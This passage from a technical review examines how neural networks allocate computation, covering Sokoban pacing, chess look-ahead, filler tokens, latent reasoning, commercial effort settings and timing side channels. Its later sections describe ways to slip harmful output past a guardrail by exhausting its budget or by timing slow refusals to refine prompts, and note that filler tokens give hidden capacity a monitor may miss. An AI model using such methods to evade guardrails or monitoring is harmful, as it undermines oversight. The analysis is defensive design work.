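In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such circles on levels of medium difficulty. Most began within the first five steps, when one wrong push can do the most damage. On hard levels, plans were worse than usual when a circle began, with a probe score of 51 compared with 68 at similar moments elsewhere. They also improved faster during circles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. These figures are correlations, so the team also ran three interventions:

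- Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- Whenever the network was about to walk in a circle, the team made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.
- The original network had no option to wait, so the team trained new versions that could wait at a lower cost than moving. As the cost of waiting fell from 0.1 to 0.05 per step, waiting replaced more of the walking, while the total number of steps spent on circles and waiting stayed about the same.

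Together, these results are good evidence that the network uses most of its circles to gain computing time. Some circles are probably accidental, and the network also circles until time runs out once it has made a level unsolvable. The versions that could wait solved between 60% and 70% of levels, and they solved fewer as the penalty for waiting shrank, so easier access to extra time did not improve performance.

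The budget of nine layers per move never changes, but the network influences how many moves it makes before an irreversible push, and therefore how much total computation it does before that push. A designer who checked only the computation per move would miss this.

### Why pacing needs an environment and a memory

A network can gain from walking in a circle only if the environment offers moves that do no harm, the network keeps its internal state from one move to the next, and training rewards it for what happens several moves later.

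Taufeeque and colleagues compared the network with a stateless one, which processes each position from scratch. The stateless network also plans. A probe on its internal state scored 84.5, nearly as high as for the original network, and the plan formed mostly in the early and middle layers. But the plan did not improve from one move to the next, so the stateless network could not gain time by pacing. It solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the original, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

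*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) measures how far time between moves can replace depth. The researchers trained networks to play Sokoban, with and without a state carried from one move to the next, at three levels of computation per move. With a carried state, performance stopped improving at two to four layers. Networks without one did worse at every budget, and those with the largest budget were still improving at 16 layers. The team also probed two networks with a carried state. The four-layer network had more complete plans at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves and played almost equally well. The networks may have used moves they would have made anyway, so this is evidence that they benefit from outside computation but not that they seek it.

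The Scientist AI's Predictor could not use this route, because it is stateless and its training never rewards the later effects of its answers.

A stateless model can still carry out computation through visible text. If the scaffold puts earlier answers into the next query, the text serves as memory. If a hand-coded rule draws more samples whenever the Predictor's answers disagree, those answers influence how long the whole system computes. An Explainer that writes token by token can prolong its own computation by writing more, even when the number of sets it fills is fixed. Limiting the length of its text would prevent this.

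### Look-ahead in a single pass

The strongest evidence of planning in a single pass comes from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Its policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The most studied version has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares as a token.

Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that this network looks ahead. They studied the third move of a puzzle, which is the player's second, after the opponent has replied. When they patched the internal state on individual squares, the square where the third move ends had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first. They also found an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that carries information from that square to the square where the first move ends. A probe could predict the third move with about 90% accuracy on puzzles that the network solved. *The Algorithm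 Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) repeated these experiments on new positions.

Leela's training matters for the Scientist AI because it led to look-ahead in a network rewarded only for accurate predictions. The training games come from self-play, but the policy network only learns to predict how often a hand-coded search examines each move. Look-ahead developed even though the engine already has this search, which is some evidence against the conjecture that hard-coding search discourages a network from learning its own. This may be an unusual case, though, because training a network to predict the search's results directly rewards it for imitating the search.

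Cruz found traces of look-ahead up to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. The probe's accuracy at that distance was low but still better than on an untrained network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to play the other, so it seems to evaluate more than one line.

The network may evaluate candidate moves at the same time. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the features that support different candidate moves in another Leela network and found that their pathways run largely in parallel. In one position, the network gave a queen move that delivers immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues attribute this to features that give too much weight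 to a defensive concern about a pawn.

A network with room to develop several lines at once does not have to choose which to extend. The chess results show look-ahead and flexible use, but unlike the Sokoban results, they therefore provide little evidence of line selection. Even a network that did select lines could make only a limited number of successive choices in 15 layers.

Two other findings are also examples of flexible use. Cruz found that the head that carries look-ahead information matters most when the opponent recaptures on the square of the first move and the player then moves elsewhere. When all three moves end on the same square, two other heads matter more. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia-3, a network that imitates human play. According to its title, a higher skill level brings deeper attention layers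 into use while the weights stay the same.

### When later layers change the answer

Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether the chess network settles early. They used the logit lens, which turns the internal state after each layer into move probabilities as if the later layers were missing, and had the resulting players compete against each other. The player made from the first six layers had a rating of 993, and the one made from the first eleven reached only 1,082. With all fifteen layers, the rating was 2,268, and the last layer alone added about 600 points.

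The final ranking of the moves emerges only in the last few layers, which is nearly the opposite of early settling. Cutting the network short would therefore ruin its play. The layers in the flat middle stretch may still prepare information that only the last layers turn into good moves.

Later layers can also make a network's answer worse. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but later layers ranked it lower. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such positions and found the usual signs of look-ahead in them. The last layers tended to replace the winning move with a safer-looking one. When the team steered the network against its bias toward safety, it solved 72% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved.

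The correct calculation was therefore present and influenced the output, but it did not determine the final answer. An auditor who finds a planning mechanism in a Predictor still has to test whether its answers follow the plan.

### Strong play is weak evidence of search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes a 270-million-parameter network trained to play chess without explicit search at run time. The network's strong play alone does not show that it searches internally.

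Even the network's playing strength is hard to determine. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that its rating was 2,895 against people in online blitz games but 2,299 in a tournament of chess programs. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) limits its claim of grandmaster-level play to human opponents and notes that the network does not fully match Stockfish 16, the search program it learned from.

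*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the network's rating drops from 2,750 to closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Almost all the rules stay the same, so a general search procedure should still work. The drop suggests that much of the network's strength depends on familiar patterns, although a network that searches could also play worse if it evaluated unfamiliar positions poorly.

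When Miłosz and colleagues trained a strong chess network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy improved more than with any other method they tried, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points. Studies of look-ahead mainly use puzzles, so a mechanism that helps solve puzzles may matter less in ordinary games.

### Filler tokens

Language models can sometimes use extra computation that leaves no readable reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with filler tokens such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question. It came between the question and the answer, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Each prompt contained ten solved examples in the same format. These were some of the results, in percent correct:

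| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

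The largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is doubtful. Researchers cannot insert filler into that model's answer through its interface, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this may have affected which answers they could count. The margin of error for the 91.7% is consistent with a sample of about 80 answers, whereas most of the other margins are consistent with about 1,000. The counted answers may have come from unusually easy problems.

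The test shows that filler can change accuracy, but not that the model works on the question while processing it. Several experiments examined the internal states of Qwen3-235B. When the task was to count variables in computer code, a filler list of animal names improved accuracy much more than Fibonacci numbers did. From the 15th of the model's 94 layers onwards, a probe could read the correct answer more easily from the states at the animal names than from those at the numbers. Copying the early-layer states from the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy.

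Other results point to a different explanation. On multiplication without solved examples, filler still helped when the team blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text. Those positions had no access to the question, so the model could not have used them to work on it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may instead change the positions of the tokens or how the model distributes its attention. On another model, Qwen3.5-397B, some word lists reduced accuracy to nearly zero, often because the model stopped using the short answer format.

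When the model works on the question during the filler, it uses computation flexibly, because the same positions serve different calculations. The filler is not outside computation, since the researchers fixed the amount and the model could not request more. They also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B to write its own filler. The model came to strongly favor certain words, but the filler did not lastingly improve accuracy.

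A designer who wants to limit internal computation should still count filler tokens in the budget, because they add width that a reader of the text might overlook. Baherwani and colleagues showed in a synthetic test that this hidden capacity can also serve a second task.

### Trained workspaces

Designers can also train a model to use such positions. Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, add fixed "memory blocks" after the question. Each block normally has two workspace tokens between a start marker and an end marker. Training has two stages:

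1. The model gets one block for each step of a written solution and learns to predict the next step after each block. It cannot see the earlier written steps, so it has to use the blocks for the intermediate work.
2. The written steps disappear. Every question gets the same number of blocks, and the model learns to give the final answer after each of them, with more weight on later blocks.

The model then processes the question and all the blocks in one forward pass. On two sets of maths word problems, this matched or exceeded earlier methods of reasoning without text. Training teaches identical blocks to hold different intermediate results for different questions, so the model uses a fixed budget flexibly. The results don't show that it assigns more blocks to the calculations that need them.

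### Answers that settle early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that a fixed workspace can go largely unused. They studied Coconut and CODI, two methods that replace written reasoning with a fixed number of internal states. For every question, the model produced six of these states one at a time, feeding each back as its next input.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the models' internal steps short and checked whether the answer changed. On two sets of logic questions, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no internal steps. Ordinary models that reason in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their steps on those questions. On arithmetic, the models with internal steps needed at least some of them to reach their usual answer.

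The logic results are evidence that the models settled on an answer early, not that they stopped early, since they ran all six steps every time. The results show that the answer did not depend on the later steps, but those steps may not have been completely inactive. The models may also have done some of the search while reading the question.

The result also overturns some researchers' explanation that gains like Coconut's on logic questions came from a parallel search in the internal steps. Coconut, using a small GPT-2 model, had scored 98% on one set of these questions, compared with 76% for a model that answered immediately. But Coconut had also trained on worked solutions, which the other model never saw. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer both with and without the internal steps, the difference in accuracy on logic questions almost disappeared.

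Even on arithmetic, the internal steps changed these combined models' accuracy by no more than 2.4 percentage points in three of four cases. In the fourth, they raised it by 5.9 points. Internal steps can therefore change individual answers without making the model much more accurate.

Settling can also happen between layers. Sandmann and colleagues cite 2024 work on language models whose prompts contained false examples. The right answer was readable in the middle layers, but the false examples led later layers to override it. Anokhin and colleagues cite a study in which researchers skipped, reordered or ran in parallel some middle layers of language models, with little loss on some tasks. If skipping a layer does not change an answer, the layer was unnecessary for that answer, but another layer may have done the same work.

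Written reasoning shows a similar pattern. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal state long before a monitor could detect it in the written reasoning. The text written after that point may be unnecessary for reaching the answer, although it could still help check it. An early-stopping rule could save this computation, but the chess results show the rule would need testing on each kind of question.

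### Attention heads that idle

Individual attention heads can also do almost nothing on some inputs. A head gives each token *j* a weight $a_j$ and adds up their contributions $v_j$,

$$\text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad \sum_j a_j=1.$$

Because the weights must add up to 1, the head cannot give every token zero weight, but it can put nearly all the weight on a token that contributes almost nothing. If that token has a weight of 0.98 and a contribution of size 0.01, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.02 with contributions of size 1, the output has a size of at most about 0.03. Language models often use the first token in this way, a pattern known as an attention sink.

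The head still runs in full, so this saves no computation and gives no other head more time. It is closer to idling than to controlling how much computation is used. High attention to one token does not prove that the head is idling, because the token's contribution might be large. An ablation on the same inputs can test this.

A head can matter for some inputs and not for others, as with the chess head that carries look-ahead information. In two types of puzzle that Cruz studied, patching any single head had little effect. The heads may have been inactive on those puzzles, or several may have contributed to the same function, so that patching only one changed little.

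### Planning without weighing the value of planning

A network could plan well without estimating whether more planning would be worthwhile. To show that a network uses such an estimate, researchers would need to find an internal estimate of how much a further computation would improve the result. They would then need to show that changing this estimate changes what the network computes next, and that the estimate is not just a measure of how good a plan is.

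Suppose a Sokoban network has almost certainly found a good route. A second route looks slightly worse, but one unexplored corner might make it much better. More work on the first route is unlikely to change the decision, so a controller that weighed the value of computation would explore the corner. The mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 tends to do the opposite, because the stronger route suppresses the weaker one. Researchers could build such levels to test this difference directly.

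Pacing comes closer to weighing the value of computation, since it carries a penalty and tends to begin when the plan is poor. But the waiting experiment does not quite fit this interpretation. When the penalty for waiting fell by half, total thinking time hardly changed, although a network that weighed penalties against benefits should have increased it unless the extra time was worth very little. A probe for whether the network was in a circle also did poorly, scoring 31 against 13 for always answering yes, so the network may not represent that it is pacing.

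A simple habit, such as avoiding pushes while the plan has gaps, could explain most of the evidence. Training would then have set the balance between extra computation and its benefits in advance, much as a designer does when choosing a fixed budget. Such a habit might fail on unfamiliar problems. When the 2024 team adapted the network to larger levels, the network solved one of them only after the team gave it 128 thinking steps at the start. It had up to 1,000 moves on these levels and could have paced for longer, but its own pacing did not give it enough time.

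## Budgets in deployed systems

Commercial language models can gain computing time by generating more text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models that set the length of their own reasoning on each request. The operator, usually a business that builds the model into its software, can ask for more or less reasoning and cap the total. None of the three companies recommends setting a fixed number of reasoning tokens for its current models.

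### Requests and hard limits

Each company offers a setting that the model interprets and a limit that it cannot exceed.

| Company | Setting the model interprets | Hard limit | Can the operator switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Effort: low, medium, high, xhigh or max | Total output tokens | Not on Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5; on Haiku 5.5, yes, up to high effort |
| OpenAI | Effort: from none to max, depending on the model | Total output tokens | Not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
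| Google (Gemini 3 series) | Thinking level: minimal, low, medium or high | Total output tokens | Not on Gemini 3.1 Pro; "minimal" on smaller models does not guarantee it |

Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort level as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, the model still reasons about hard problems, but less than it would at higher effort. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model "decides for itself whether to think and how much". OpenAI describes effort as guidance too, and its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks at every level. Google's models adjust their reasoning to the request by default.

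The hard limit covers the reasoning and the answer together. Google's *Gemini thinking* calls it a "hard cutoff enforced by the infrastructure" and notes that it does not change how the model allocates its reasoning. If a model would use 5,000 tokens to reason and 500 to answer, an operator who sets a limit of 4,000 pays for 4,000 tokens and gets no answer. OpenAI therefore suggests that new users leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. The limit caps the cost of a request, but it is a poor way to make a model reason briefly.

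Ordinary text can also change how much a model reasons. Anthropic advises operators that adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message suppresses reasoning, and that asking the model to think hard encourages it. This is convenient for operators but a problem for a guardrail, because the text it inspects could contain the same sentence. Setting an effort level alone wouldn't prevent this.

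### From token budgets to effort levels

In 2025, Google introduced a thinking budget with Gemini 2.5 that let operators request a specific number of tokens, from 128 to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google Cloud calls the budget a "soft upper limit", and Google warns that the model might use more or fewer tokens. In November 2025, Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* introduced thinking levels as "relative guidelines", with the stated aims of simplifying settings and giving developers more control.

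Anthropic made the same change over about five months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, accepts both an effort level and a token budget for reasoning. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic recommended using the effort level instead and announced that it would remove the budget. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026 according to the developer blog baeseokjae (2026), returns an error if a request contains a token budget. *Adaptive thinking*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, lists the same restriction for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which also don't allow operators to switch reasoning off.

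Anthropic justifies adaptive reasoning by saying that it suits workloads that mix trivial and complex requests, and long agent tasks whose steps need different amounts of thought. Branwen makes the same efficiency argument, which supports using a hand-coded rule to allocate compute as much as it supports using a trained model.

OpenAI kept effort labels but changed which ones it offered. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium and had no "none" setting. GPT-5.1 defaulted to "none", so it did no reasoning unless the operator requested it. GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to medium again, and neither it nor GPT-6.2 Astra accepts "none". OpenAI also added a separate "pro" mode that does more work per answer at any effort level, and it charges for all of that work.

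The amount of computation an operator gets from an effort setting can change with the model. Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so an operator who never set a level gets a lower one after upgrading. The same label also produces a different amount of reasoning on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5, and Anthropic recommends testing all the levels again. A fixed sample count written in code would stay the same when the model changed.

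### How much the setting matters

In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels. The model used 13.1 million output tokens on the full set of tests at low effort and 143.7 million at max, and its combined score rose from 58 to 66, or about 2.3 points per doubling of tokens. At xhigh, it scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task. At max, it scored one point higher and cost $3.76 per task, 38% more. In a separate comparison on a different scale, Artificial Analysis lists xhigh as the best level, although it may be tied with max.

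Lower effort levels can greatly reduce quality on longer work. The Decoder reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests on workplace tasks, Claude Opus 5 had an Elo rating of 1,470 at medium effort and 1,223 at low effort. On the standard Elo scale, the medium setting would win about 81% of direct comparisons with the low one.

Comparisons between companies are less informative because they often test models at different settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model at xhigh effort with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort on a coding benchmark. The difference in their scores, 49.1% against 41.1%, reflects both the models and the settings.

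McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Working mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, they tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the software summarised earlier work when the text grew too long. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it was told only that the answer had been saved. The table shows how much the average score rose when the token budget increased from its usual size to the largest tested.

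| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

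The two large gains varied widely between models, with a spread of 10 to 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. On that benchmark, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving with more tokens. A newer model may therefore lose more accuracy under a fixed budget that was adequate for an older one.

These budgets covered whole runs. McFadyen and colleagues kept the effort level constant and allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, the amount at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. The results therefore show the value of more calls and more attempts, but not of longer reasoning within one call.

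### When more computation does harm

The scores in the table cannot fall as the budget grows, because a run got credit for its best answer even if the model later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs without feedback by only their first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most strongly on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved to a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models kept correct answers once they had them.

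On medical questions, a model given extra attempts can lose a correct answer it already had. The published result doesn't show whether last answers were worse than first ones, so stopping after one attempt might not fix this. In a small pilot, a language model that picked among all the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. Anthropic warns that max effort can cause "overthinking" in Opus 4.7 on tasks that need structured output or don't need much intelligence.

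Few of the runs without feedback used up their budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of them ended because the model had repeated itself, as did all of them on HealthBench. A hand-coded rule stopped a run after three consecutive answers with the same meaning, although another language model compared the answers. Some of the flat curves may therefore reflect this rule, since nobody knows what the models would have submitted next.

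Dividing the tokens among separate runs often worked better than using them all in one long run. With the same total, ten shorter runs solved 60.6% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam at least once, compared with 41.7% for a single run. Gains on the three benchmarks with tools were 3 to 6 points, and newer models tended to gain less on every benchmark. These figures assume a checker that can recognise a correct answer among the ten. The Scientist AI's averaged route has no such checker, so the figures only weakly support using independent samples there.

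### From agents to a system that only answers questions

Much of this evidence comes from agents. On three of the five benchmarks, the models ran code and used the results, so a larger budget also gave them more outside information. Evidence from effort levels has the same problem, because lower effort reduces tool calls as well as reasoning, and Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check at low effort in long agent prompts. The two benchmarks without tools are closer to the Scientist AI's task, but they grade answers rather than the accuracy of probabilities.

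Agents also make hard limits look weaker than they would be in a question-answering system. Anthropic's output limit applies to each request, so an agent can produce more than the limit by using many requests for one task, while a system that answers in a single request must fit its whole output within the limit.

The companies publish little about how they train models to allocate compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model learned from a penalty per token, from examples of short reasoning, or from results in deployment such as waiting times. The last possibility matters for the safety argument about outcomes in the world. Independent tests show what the effort setting does, but none of them compares a model's own allocation with a hand-coded rule on the same model, so they don't show what the training contributed.

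Usage records would not help much in identifying the most accurate allocation either. If operators choose max for their hardest tasks and low for routine ones, the records could show more failures at max even if max improves every answer. Many operators also choose a level for its price or speed, or never change the default, so a setting's popularity is weak evidence of its accuracy.

### Inputs that waste computation

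In an adaptive system, whoever writes the input influences the operator's computing costs. Suppose 90% of queries take one second of computing and the rest take ten, for an average of 1.9 seconds. An attacker who sends only ten-second queries uses 5.3 times the average computing time per query. If the operator bought only enough machines for the average, other users will have to wait.

Attackers can make a model use extra computation whether its allocation rule is hand-coded or trained. Under a confidence rule, the network keeps computing on any input that keeps its confidence low. A trained controller keeps allocating computation to any input that resembles those where more computation helped during training. With a reasoning model, an attacker can try asking it to think hard.

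A cap limits the waste, but designers must decide what happens when a query reaches it. If a guardrail releases the answer, an attacker can get a harmful one through by exhausting the budget. If it withholds the answer, an attacker who can add text to other people's queries can block their answers. Designers can easily make the wrong choice by accident. When an OpenAI model reaches its limit during reasoning, it may return no visible text, which careless code could treat as "no objection".

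A strictly fixed budget prevents the attack because every query gets the same processing time. But if some queries need ten seconds, the system takes ten seconds on all of them, so the operator always has the 5.3-fold increase that the attacker would have caused.

### Running time that reveals the input

Variable computation can also reveal private information. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks using Timing Side Channel* (2022) gives a simple test that compares the distributions of a system's running times on two possible inputs. If the distributions differ, an observer who sees only the running time can learn something about the input.

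Bayes' rule gives the amount. For two possible facts *a* and *b* about an input and a running time *t*,

$$\frac{P(a\mid t)}{P(b\mid t)}=\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\times\frac{P(t\mid a)}{P(t\mid b)}.$$

A skin-cancer classifier might stop early on 40% of harmless moles and 2% of malignant ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a mole on which it stops early is 20 times as likely to be harmless as malignant, a probability of about 95%. An observer who can tell that the classifier stopped early can infer this without seeing the image or the answer.

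Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, were the first to demonstrate this leak in networks that adapt their computation to the input. They tested six designs, some with hand-set confidence thresholds and some with trained components that skip layers. The attacker was another customer on the victim's local network, who could time encrypted traffic but not read it. The attack had two steps:

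1. The attacker sends the service images whose class is already known and records the response times.
2. A small network learns to predict the class from the time, and the attacker applies it to the victim's query.

The headline result, a 9.89-fold improvement over guessing, applies to few inputs. One of the layer-skipping networks sorted pictures into ten classes, so a random guess at the class was right 10% of the time. The attacker was right 98.9% of the time for the 4.8% of pictures with one characteristic running time, but only 25.9% of the time over all pictures.

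The leak was also detectable over the public internet, with the server about 700 miles away. For one skin-cancer classifier, the attacker was right 69% of the time overall and about 86% of the time on nearly a quarter of the images, compared with 50% for guessing. Akinsanya and Brennan assumed that the server handles each query separately. Batching, which removes much of the speed gain from early stopping, would probably also make the timing differences harder to detect.

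In later work, *FedLeaks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) note that not all adaptive networks are vulnerable, but they consider an attacker who can influence training. Such an attacker is a particular worry for learned allocation, because they might also influence which inputs take longer.

A timing leak could help an attacker get past a guardrail. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* describes attacks on an object detector whose running time leaked information. The attackers used the leak to craft images that evaded detection, with better results than an attack that used only the detector's decisions. A guardrail that samples longer near its release threshold would have a similar weakness. An attacker could infer from a slow refusal that the prompt was close to passing, then adjust the wording and try again.

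The detector also shows that a fixed network does not guarantee a fixed running time. The detector's leak came from the step that removes duplicate detections, which is ordinary code outside the network.

### Constant running time and its price

If every query takes the same time, the last fraction in Bayes' rule equals one for any pair of inputs, so the observer's probabilities don't change, however precise the clock. Making the times only partly uniform doesn't achieve this. When Akinsanya and Brennan made one skin-cancer classifier less likely to stop early, its running time in their test rose from 37.9 to 55.8 seconds and its accuracy from 84.1% to 87.2%. The attacker's overall success rate also rose slightly, from 66% to 70%. Only 0.5% of images now fell into the fastest group, but the attacker identified all of those correctly.

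The operator can make running time constant in two ways:

- The system can keep computing until the maximum time, on useful work or on dummy instructions. In the example with one- and ten-second queries, this costs 5.3 times as much computing.
- The system can finish early and hold the answer back. Users wait ten seconds for everything, but the processor can serve someone else in the meantime.

Delaying answers preserves most of the savings from adaptive computation, so the main drawback for users is a longer wait. However, delay hides the amount of computation less well. Another user of the machine might notice when the processor becomes free, and a bill that lists reasoning tokens shows the amount of work directly.

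Padding with dummy instructions has a weakness too. *MICRO25 GateBleed Presentation (2026)* describes an attack on Intel processors that gets around it by exploiting power gating, which saves power by switching off idle circuits. Two queries that nominally take the same time can still leave the hardware in different states.

A compromise that adds less delay is to allow a few standard running times. If the system returns every answer after exactly one second or exactly ten, the time of one answer reveals at most one bit, and the average wait in the example stays at 1.9 seconds. With four standard times, each answer's time reveals at most two bits. One bit may still be too much when it separates harmless moles from malignant ones, or when an attacker can send the guardrail thousands of variations of the same prompt.
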